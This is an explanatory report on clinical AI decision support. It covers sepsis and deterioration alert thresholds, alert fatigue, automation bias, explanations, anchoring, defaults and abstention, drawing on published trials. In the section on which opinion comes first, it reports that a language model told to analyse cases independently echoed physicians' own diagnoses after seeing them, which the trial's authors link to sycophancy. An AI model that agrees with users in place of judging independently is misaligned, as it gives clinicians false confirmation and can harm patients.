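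Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the actual scheme likewise redirected livers from younger to older patients. They also report that death rates became equal across age groups and that fewer patients died after a short time on the waiting list. These results are the best argument for the score, since they suggest that older patients had previously been at a disadvantage.

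A longer horizon would also favour some patients over others. With no limit, younger patients would rank above older ones in most comparisons, which many people would regard as age discrimination. Predictions for 20 years ahead are also much less reliable, because they depend on data from patients who had their transplants decades ago, when care was different. Five years is easier to defend as a limit on what the models can predict than as a judgement about how much of a patient's future should count. More accurate models would not settle how much should count, so people accountable to patients need to decide that openly.

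Patients with liver cancer die sooner on the transplant waiting list than patients without cancer whose livers work equally well. MELD-Na, a score calculated from blood tests that the United States has used to rank patients, predicts survival less well for patients with cancer because a tumour can be dangerous while the liver still functions. But their livers often work better than those of other patients on the list, so most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. Ranking by expected benefit therefore tends to put many cancer patients lower than ranking by risk of dying on the list, if the estimate of that risk accounts for the tumour.

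### Questions to answer before fixing an outcome

Developers can examine a proposed label before they train a model. The questions below use the example of the hypothetical sepsis alert, whose label requires a culture order, an antibiotic order and a worsening organ score.

- Would the label exist if no clinician had suspected the disease? For the alert it would not. The developers could have physicians review a random sample of records without culture orders, to estimate how many septic patients the label misses.
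- Would another expert have recorded the same answer? Two or more physicians should judge the same sample independently, and the developers should publish how often they agree.
- When does the outcome begin, and what might staff have done by then? The developers should list every input that reflects a clinician's suspicion, such as a lactate order, and report the alert's accuracy before the first of them.
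- Would the patient want to avoid this outcome, or does it matter mainly to the hospital? A definition written for quality reports may leave out patients who need treatment. Former sepsis patients could help to choose between definitions, because some consequences, such as lasting weakness, don't appear in an organ score.
- Who moves up or down the ranking if the label or the period changes? The alert looks eight hours ahead. Training a second version with a 24-hour window would show whether the shorter one neglects patients who deteriorate slowly, and the hospital could then decide whether earlier warnings for them are worth more false alarms for everyone else.

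## Setting the threshold and the number of alerts

Once the developers have defined the outcome, someone has to choose the threshold. Lowering it finds more ill patients but adds false alerts, so the best threshold depends on how much a correct alert helps and how much harm a false one does.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if the patient has it and *H* the harm of acting if the patient does not, both compared with doing nothing and measured in the same unit. The expected gain from acting is

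*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*,

which is positive when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

For the hypothetical sepsis alert, *B* is mainly the better chance of survival from earlier antibiotics, while *H* includes side effects, cost and staff time. If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients with that risk, one gains nine units and the other nine lose one unit each, so the total benefit of treating them all equals the total harm. If *B* were 19 times *H*, the threshold would fall to 5%.

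Trials can estimate how many lives early antibiotics save and how often the drugs cause harm, but deciding how many cases of harm are worth accepting to save one life is a value judgement. Two hospitals with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about it.

Every threshold implies such a judgement, even if nobody made it deliberately. A probability threshold of *t* implies that *B* is (1 − *t*)/*t* times *H*. Vendors often supply a default threshold, as Epic does for its sepsis model, and a hospital that accepts the default also accepts the ratio of *B* to *H* that it implies. When the score is not a probability, as with Epic's, the hospital can calculate this ratio only after measuring what proportion of patients at the threshold score develop the condition.

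Developers can also inherit a threshold without examining it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a research system that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. Its developers found that nothing justified their threshold of 0.72. If the scores are calibrated, that threshold implies that a needless alert does 2.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 0.72, the system detected only 4.3% of the periods that preceded a deterioration. The developers switched to 0.153, the value that maximised F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The system then detected 35.2% of these periods, and 27.9% of its alerts were correct. If the scores are calibrated, the new threshold implies that a correct alert does about 5.5 times as much good as a needless one does harm. That ratio is still accidental,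 because F1 takes no account of harm or benefit.

### How many alerts are correct

Suppose a hospital runs the sepsis alert on 10,000 inpatients, of whom 500 develop sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80%, the tool flags 400 of the 500 and misses 100. With a specificity of 90%, it also flags 950 of the 9,500 patients without sepsis. Physicians therefore receive 1,350 alerts, and about 30% are correct. The table shows what happens if sepsis is rarer but sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The last column assumes that physicians treat everyone flagged and that *B* is nine times *H*.

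| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Net benefit, in units of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 950 | 30% | +2,650 |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | −270 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | −927 |

When sepsis is five times rarer, the number of correct alerts falls by 80%, but the total number of alerts falls only from 1,350 to 1,070. Staff do about four-fifths as much work for a fifth of the benefit, and treating everyone flagged now does more harm than good. This can happen when a hospital copies the cut-off of a hospital with sicker patients. If it first recalibrated the model to its own patients, their scores would be lower and fewer patients would exceed the 10% cut-off.

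*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends that developers report the number of alerts and the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one true case. In the table, staff must evaluate 3.4 patients per true case in a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis, and 13.4 in one where 1% do. The area under the curve (the C-statistic) would be the same in both hospitals.

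A positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged, including patients far above the threshold, so a value of 30% doesn't mean that the threshold is 30%. To decide whether to lower a threshold, a hospital should look only at the alerts this would add. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* gives such a figure for a points-based score used with frail older patients. Adding a rule that triggers an alarm whenever any single vital sign is extremely abnormal would, every ten days on a 24-bed ward, detect about one more event and add about 14 alarms, 13 of them false. By the threshold rule, the addition is worthwhile only if detecting the event does more than 13 times as much good as a false alarm does harm.

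These examples count each patient once, but a tool that recalculates its score every hour can flag the same patient many times a day. Developers can limit this with a refractory period, a set time after each alert when the tool sends no more alerts about that patient. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study in children's intensive care, compared refractory periods of 12 and 24 hours with no refractory period. In the research system with the unexplained threshold, grouping alerts from the same episode reduced the number of alerts about tenfold.

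### Alert fatigue

The threshold rule treats each alert separately, but physicians may pay less attention to each one as alerts become more numerous and more of them turn out to be useless. This is known as alert fatigue.

Most of the evidence comes from medication alerts, which follow fixed rules and warn, for example, that two drugs interact. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different hospitals and kinds of alert. High override rates do not prove alert fatigue, since an attentive physician may have good reasons to reject a warning.

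*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested possible causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 drug alerts. They were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

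The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted about a fifth of them. If a fourth reminder reduced acceptance from 20% to 14%, the number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the decline. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

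The study did not support two common explanations. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Removing repeats therefore looks more promising than redesigning old alerts to seem new. If extra alerts make physicians ignore correct ones, *H* should include that loss, and the threshold should be higher than one calculated only from side effects and staff time.

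The evidence on AI alerts is weaker. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that AI tools often send more alerts than older rules because they update their predictions continuously, and that tools from different vendors can send overlapping alerts about the same patient. Modi cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts were more accurate. The article is an opinion piece, and the association it cites does not show that alerts caused the exhaustion, because busy wards may have more of both. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, not all of which use AI. Thirty studies reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive ones, and staff in some hospitals had switched alarms off.

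Clinicians sometimes want additional alerts. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared on opening a patient's chart for another reason, but wanted a new alert when all of a patient's blood results were back. Some participants felt little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that surveys its staff could mistake their low fatigue for a sign that its alerts work well.

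### Matching alerts to the staff who respond

A hospital can also start from the number of alerts its staff can handle, then find the threshold that produces that number. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for AI in intensive care, recommends agreeing on an "alert budget" with the clinical team before training the model. In its illustration, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, or 120 scores a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day. If they will accept only two, the threshold must be high enough that at most 1.7% of scores exceed it. The unit can also require at least one alert in three to be useful, and reject the model if no threshold meets both conditions.

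A hospital still needs the threshold rule when staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts. Suppose the rule gives a threshold of 10%, but staff can respond only to patients whose predicted risk is above 15%. The hospital should use 15% for now, but patients between 10% and 15% would also benefit from a response, and more staff could provide it. If staff had time for everyone above 5%, the hospital should still use 10%, because treating patients below that level would do more harm than good on average.

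The best-known attempt to match alerts to staff is the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals. Every hour it estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. *Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals* (Escobar, Turk and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-hospital pilot in which the system issued alerts only every six hours, partly because of limited resources and concern about alert fatigue. One hospital averaged two alerts a day and the other four.

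*What do we do after the pilot is done* explains that Kaiser removed the scores from ward clinicians' screens before extending the system to the other 19 hospitals. Specially trained remote nurses received the alerts instead and reviewed each patient's chart. They contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the physician. The rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

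*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that the system alerted when a patient's 12-hour risk was 8% or more, which implies that *B* is 11.5 times *H*. This threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, at a sensitivity of 49%, so Kaiser accepted that the alerts would miss about half of all deteriorations. The pilot team linked the frequency of alerts, but not the 8% threshold itself, to staff capacity.

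Among patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals where the system was active, compared with 20.4% where it was not yet. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system active (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Among patients who did not trigger an alert, the death rate was no higher where the system was active, so there was little sign that the extra attention to others harmed them.

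Kaiser did not randomise patients, and practical considerations determined when most hospitals started using the system. The researchers found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they could not rule out a broader improvement in hospital culture. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the whole programme than for the model or its threshold. Escobar contrasts the programme with an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, a points system based on vital signs. Frontline nurses at other hospitals largely ignored that version, and it did not reduce deaths. The comparison suggests that it matters who responds, but the two programmes also used different scores.

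Remote screening also changes the threshold calculation. A false alert takes up some of a remote nurse's time reviewing a chart, whereas the same alert on a ward might interrupt a physician or lead to needless antibiotics. Because *H* is smaller, a hospital can justify a lower threshold for reviewing the chart while keeping a higher one for starting treatment. Escobar acknowledges that not every hospital can afford this arrangement, since Kaiser spread the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals.

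### Who should choose, and for whom

Vendors have data from many hospitals and can test a threshold more thoroughly than a small hospital could. Unlike vendors, ward staff know how many nurses are on duty at night and deal with the false alerts, but they may give too little weight to missed cases, which are less visible than interruptions. At Kaiser, according to AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, clinical and technical teams developed the alert criteria together. Such a group can estimate the alert burden well. Patients should also have a say in the ratio of *B* to *H*, since they bear the consequences of both missed illness and needless treatment.

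The threshold also needs revision once staff have used the tool. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes cancer clinics whose alerts followed fixed rules about symptoms that patients reported. Clinical teams debated the thresholds and revisited them many times. When managers saw many alerts for pain on the day after surgery, when pain is normal, they changed the rules so that certain questions did not trigger alerts in the first days.

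Hospitals have good reasons to use different thresholds. Their disease rates differ, and a cut-off that works in one may do harm in another, as the sepsis table shows. A common threshold, however, helps staff who move between hospitals understand what an alert means, and it lets regulators compare results. The United Kingdom uses a national score, NEWS2, for these purposes, but *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* found that NEWS2 produced high alert rates in one acute hospital. A more sophisticated electronic score might reduce them, but it would no longer match the national system. Thresholds based on local capacity also raise a fairness problem, because a patient at a poorly staffed hospital has to be sicker to receive the same attention. If hospitals publish their thresholds and the reasons for them, funders can see where a staff shortage has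 determined the threshold.

Whether thresholds should differ between patient groups depends on why the groups' results differ. If a score of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 10% in men and 15% in women, then with a single cut-off, women must be at higher risk than men before they receive help. Recalibrating the score or lowering the cut-off for women would correct this.

The decision is harder when the score is calibrated for both groups but the tool still detects a smaller share of the ill patients in one. A lower threshold for that group would make detection more equal, but patients with the same risk would receive different treatment, and the group with the lower threshold would have more false alerts and needless treatment. The threshold rule supports a different cut-off only if the benefits or harms of acting differ. Frail patients, for example, may suffer more from a drug's side effects,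 which could justify a higher threshold. Developers should base that threshold on frailty itself where the record contains it, since using age as a substitute would also raise the threshold for healthy 80-year-olds.

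## How wording, order, explanations and defaults change decisions

Once a patient's score crosses the threshold for giving advice, a tool can present that advice in different ways. If the hypothetical sepsis alert gives a patient a score of 47, the screen could display an instruction to start antibiotics or only a note that the risk of sepsis is raised. The alert could also highlight the readings behind the score, appear before or after the physician examines the patient, or open with the antibiotic order already ticked. Experiments suggest that clinicians respond quite differently to some of these versions, even though the prediction is the same.

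Most of these experiments use vignettes, written cases that participants judge on a computer. Researchers can show every participant the same patient and include errors that would be unethical to introduce on a ward. But participants know nobody will be harmed, and they usually can't re-examine the patient. Evidence from real care is scarcer and comes mainly from studies of reminders.

### How much harm wrong advice does

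The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced automation bias but didn't remove it.

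These figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping radiologists. The researchers also invented the system, and few hospitals would keep a tool that made so many errors.

Language models can mislead physicians who have been taught about AI. In a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians could choose whether to use a model's advice, which contained errors for one group and was error-free for the other. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, enrolment was 50 and the graders did not know which group each physician was in. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with erroneous advice scored 14 percentage points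 lower. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the difference was 18.3 points.

Both groups had AI, so the trial measures how much worse physicians do with bad answers than with good ones. It can't show whether they would have done better without AI, although AI-Rx presents the result as harm from exposure to AI. The trial does suggest that training and the freedom to ignore a model are not enough protection against bad answers.

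*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians. The same team ran the first trial, so this one is not an independent repeat. Physicians are shown how accurate the model usually is, along with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to the trial listing on DecenTrialz. The signal can help only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If its confidence is just as high for wrong answers, the display will mark them as safe.

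### An instruction or a flag

The wording of advice can affect whether clinicians adopt a model's bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

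One group of participants received no AI advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased language model or one the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The table shows odds ratios for the clinicians, where 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 20% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 28% of Black men. The last column shows how much a recommendation or flag raised the odds of calling the police.

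| Advice | Black compared with white | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | Effect of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased model, instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased model, instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased model, flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased model, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no measurable bias against Black or Muslim men when they decided without AI. They called the police more often for these men when they received instructions from the biased model, but not to a statistically significant degree when they received flags from the same model. Participants without clinical expertise showed the same pattern, so clinical training gave little protection.

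The experiment can't show how much of the racial bias the flag removed, because the 95% confidence intervals for Black men overlap too much. They were 1.06 to 2.25 with biased instructions and 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags. The difference in how far clinicians followed the biased model is much clearer, because the intervals of 1.81 to 4.40 for instructions and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags don't overlap.

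The advice differed in frequency as well as wording. Participants in an instruction group received a recommendation for every call, whereas those in a flag group saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that stating a man's race or religion outright may have put participants on their guard, so the group without AI may have had biases that the experiment did not detect.

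Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, from 2.74 to 1.57. A hospital that changes "start antibiotics" to "raised risk of sepsis" may therefore protect some patients from the tool's errors but lose some of the benefit when the tool is right. The change makes sense if the hospital doubts the tool, or if the right action depends on information the tool lacks, such as a patient's wish for comfort care only. It makes less sense for a warning that is nearly always correct.

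### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Many developers add explanations to predictions, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the model. A clinician who sees that the model relied on the wrong part of the image could then reject its prediction.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had made systematically biased.

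With a standard model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. A hospital can't calculate a real tool's net effect from these two figures, because that effect depends on how often the tool is wrong.

A highlighted region shows which part of an image a model used but not how the model interpreted it. A model can highlight the lungs and still get the answer wrong, and the highlighting may then make that answer look well founded. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still have much to do before they can explain a model's decisions in terms clinicians understand.

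Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

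Studies that use only correct advice can't show whether explanations are safe. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but all of the diagnostic advice in the experiment was correct, so a display that made clinicians trust everything would also have done well. To show that an explanation improves judgement, researchers have to include wrong advice and check that clinicians reject more of it when they see the explanation.

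Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and similarly concluded that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but can also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations, which harms their performance. Developers who measure only whether users trust or like an explanation may therefore select one that makes errors harder to catch. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust, in which clinicians rely on AI only when its advice deserves it.

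### Which opinion comes first

People tend to stay close to the first number or idea they receive, even when it is wrong or irrelevant, which psychologists call anchoring. An AI's diagnosis could become the anchor if a physician reads it before examining the case. This is one reason to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. They gave 70 US physicians up to six diagnostic vignettes based on real patients, along with a version of the language model GPT-4 that the researchers had adapted for the task. Of these physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary sources such as medical reference sites, then read the AI's analysis and revised or kept their answers. The AI also compared its opinion with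 the physician's and criticized both.

Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary sources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The gap of about 3 points between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference and could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

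Despite this result, anchoring on the AI's answer could do harm if the same order were used with a worse model. This AI was more accurate than the average physician, so anyone who stayed close to its answer would usually gain. When the AI came second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise may have come from taking a second look at the case.

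The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but in the AI-second group the text it received already contained that answer. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases. When the AI had analysed the same cases without seeing a physician's answer, its lists matched a physician's three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A physician who asks for a second opinion this way may get back their own opinion and become more confident in it. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, links this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users, which can arise when training rewards answers that please human raters. Running the AI on the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing the result only afterwards,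 is a simple precaution.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring more directly. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may receive the wrong treatment. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

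A common measure of how far people move towards advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. They also counted how often pathologists whose initial estimates were on the correct side of a 25% threshold for DNA sequencing followed the AI to the wrong side.

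| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

A weight near 0.5 can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces error. The pathologists did become more accurate overall, but they also moved towards the AI when it was wrong, though less strongly. In 67 of the 560 assessments, they crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, and these changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. Estimates can therefore become more accurate on average even when the changes that cross a decision threshold introduce more errors than they correct.

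Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. It did not increase the number of overturned answers, but the errors in those cases were larger. Only 19 answers were overturned under each condition, so the comparison is imprecise. Pathologists' estimates also vary from one reading to the next, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, which fits the mammogram results, but the effect of experience was inconsistent across the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed.

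Some products don't fit neatly into either order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation, tested a system that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient. An early suggestion might prompt a useful question, but it could also stop the physician from asking about other illnesses. Physicians in the simulation showed signs of relying too much on the system.

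### Defaults and reminders in cancer clinics

A default is what happens if the clinician does nothing. The best evidence about AI and defaults in real care comes from cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers wanted more oncologists to hold serious illness conversations. These are structured discussions of what patients understand about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. Most people with cancer die without a record of such a conversation.

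*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) studied 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email showing how many serious illness conversations they had held compared with their colleagues. The email also linked to a list of up to six patients who had appointments the following week and a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician received a text message suggesting a conversation. These texts were the default, and clinicians had to tick a box to decline one. The researchers randomised the order in which groups of clinics started the programme, and compared appointments before and after the start, adjusting for clinic and date.

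In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (2023), Manz, Zhang and colleagues followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the trial included 20,506 patients. The table shows unadjusted results.

| Outcome | Before the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, high-risk patients (first report) | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Conversations, high-risk patients (40 weeks) | 3.4% | 13.5% |
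| Conversations, other patients (40 weeks) | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Under the programme, conversations with high-risk patients became about four times as common, although it did not restrict what clinicians could do. About six in seven appointments with these patients still had no recorded conversation. Clinicians also held more conversations with patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because the programme made clinicians think about prognosis more often.

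Clinicians had already been receiving weekly emails that compared them with colleagues for about a year, so peer comparison alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But the trial can't isolate the effect of the default, because the risk predictions, the list and the text messages were all introduced together. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare clinicians who must decline the messages with others who must request the same messages.

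The fall in late cancer treatment is promising but uncertain. The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.7, but the adjusted figure is 0.25, a far larger effect. Only 24 patients in the comparison group received such treatment, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The other end-of-life outcomes did not change significantly. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, or whether their care matched their wishes.

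Other studies suggest that prompts can work in different settings, though their effects vary. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, physicians at community hospitals who received a message about a patient's risk of death were five times as likely to discuss the goals of care. The comparison was matched but not randomised, so other differences between the physicians or patients may explain part of the result. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a randomised trial with 4,450 patients, found only a marginal improvement when prompts to clinicians and patients were combined. Its comparison group also received an active programme, which left less room for improvement.

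### From written cases to real patients

The vignette experiments test whether clinicians can resist wrong advice when researchers know the right answer, while the cancer trials test whether a prompt makes busy clinicians do something that most of them already consider worthwhile. The fourfold rise in conversations is therefore not evidence that a default could as easily persuade oncologists to prescribe a drug they thought harmful.

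Automation bias may also be weaker, or harder to detect, in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which the researchers checked whether physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the chatbot could still have misled physicians about a few patients, because a small number of errors would hardly change the overall pattern.

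Few display choices have effects consistent enough to guide every hospital. Several studies suggest that explanations raise trust without reliably helping people detect errors. The evidence for the advantage of flags comes largely from one experiment about calling the police, and the best order probably depends on whether the model or the physician is more accurate. A hospital should therefore test a new display with its own staff, including some cases in which the advice is wrong, before deciding that it is safe.

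### Whether hospitals should steer clinicians

The usual reply to people who object to any display designed to influence physicians is that hospitals can't avoid influencing them. If the Pennsylvania clinics had sent messages only to oncologists who asked for them, the default would have been no message, which also affects patients. Manz and colleagues cite evidence that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. A reminder can correct an oversight that neither the patient nor the physician would defend, and the physician can still ignore the reminder.

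That freedom is worth less if physicians don't notice the influence. In the hotline experiment, only the clinicians who received instructions from the biased model showed a measurable bias against Black and Muslim men. Each of them saw only eight calls, too few to reveal a pattern in the model's advice. Most would presumably have rejected the pattern if they had seen it. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article, discusses such cases as a problem of attributability, or whether a decision reflects the values of the person who made it. It argues that tools that only describe a situation can reduce the problem, but that their information isn't neutral either. For example, a tool that flags a risk of violence directs attention to the danger a man may pose and away from the danger he may be in.

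Some default is unavoidable, but the hospital still has to explain why its choice is good for patients, especially when it has interests of its own. Manz and colleagues point out that programmes like theirs may help practices whose pay depends on their performance. A reminder to discuss a patient's wishes could help both the patient and the budget, but a default that steered patients away from expensive treatment without asking what they wanted might look much the same on the screen.

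Hospitals can answer part of the objection by being open about how they steer clinicians. The text messages in Pennsylvania openly encouraged a conversation and could work only if clinicians read them. But a hurried physician may sign a pre-ticked antibiotic order without realising that someone chose that setting. Hospitals can tell staff which options they have preset and why, and show them how the settings have changed prescribing. They also need to make defaults easy to reject, because a default that takes ten clicks to reject is closer to a rule.

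Patients have a stake in these choices too. The university's ethics board allowed the Pennsylvania trial without individual consent because the trial evaluated a hospital programme that posed minimal risk to clinicians and patients. That is reasonable for a reminder to talk, but if the conversations did reduce chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, the reminder also affected treatment. Many patients may have wanted less chemotherapy, and comparing their recorded wishes with the care they received would show whether they did.

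## Advice that is withheld, or given only after the physician has decided

Developers can design a tool to withhold predictions that are likely to mislead, or to show a prediction only when the physician has reached a different conclusion. They use both designs to limit automation bias, and how well either works depends on how clinicians behave when they receive no advice.

### When a tool should abstain

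Abstention means that a tool withholds its prediction on a case and leaves the decision to the clinician. Let *x* be the information in a patient's record. Let *T*(*x*) be the probability that the tool is wrong about such a patient, and *C*(*x*) the probability that a clinician working without AI is wrong. The tool abstains when

*C*(*x*) < *T*(*x*),

which means that the clinician's expected error is lower than the tool's. If some errors do more harm than others, *T* and *C* can stand for expected harm instead.

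Developers have to estimate both quantities, and *C*(*x*) is harder to estimate because it requires past cases in which clinicians decided without AI and somebody later established the right answer. A simpler tool abstains whenever its own prediction is uncertain, but the physician may do even worse than the tool on those patients.

The rule also assumes that clinicians who learn of an abstention decide as they would without AI, so that *C*′(*x*) = *C*(*x*), where *C*′(*x*) is their probability of error after they learn of it. In the invented example below, the tool is better than clinicians on 800 ordinary cases and worse on 200 unusual ones, and clinicians accept every prediction they see.

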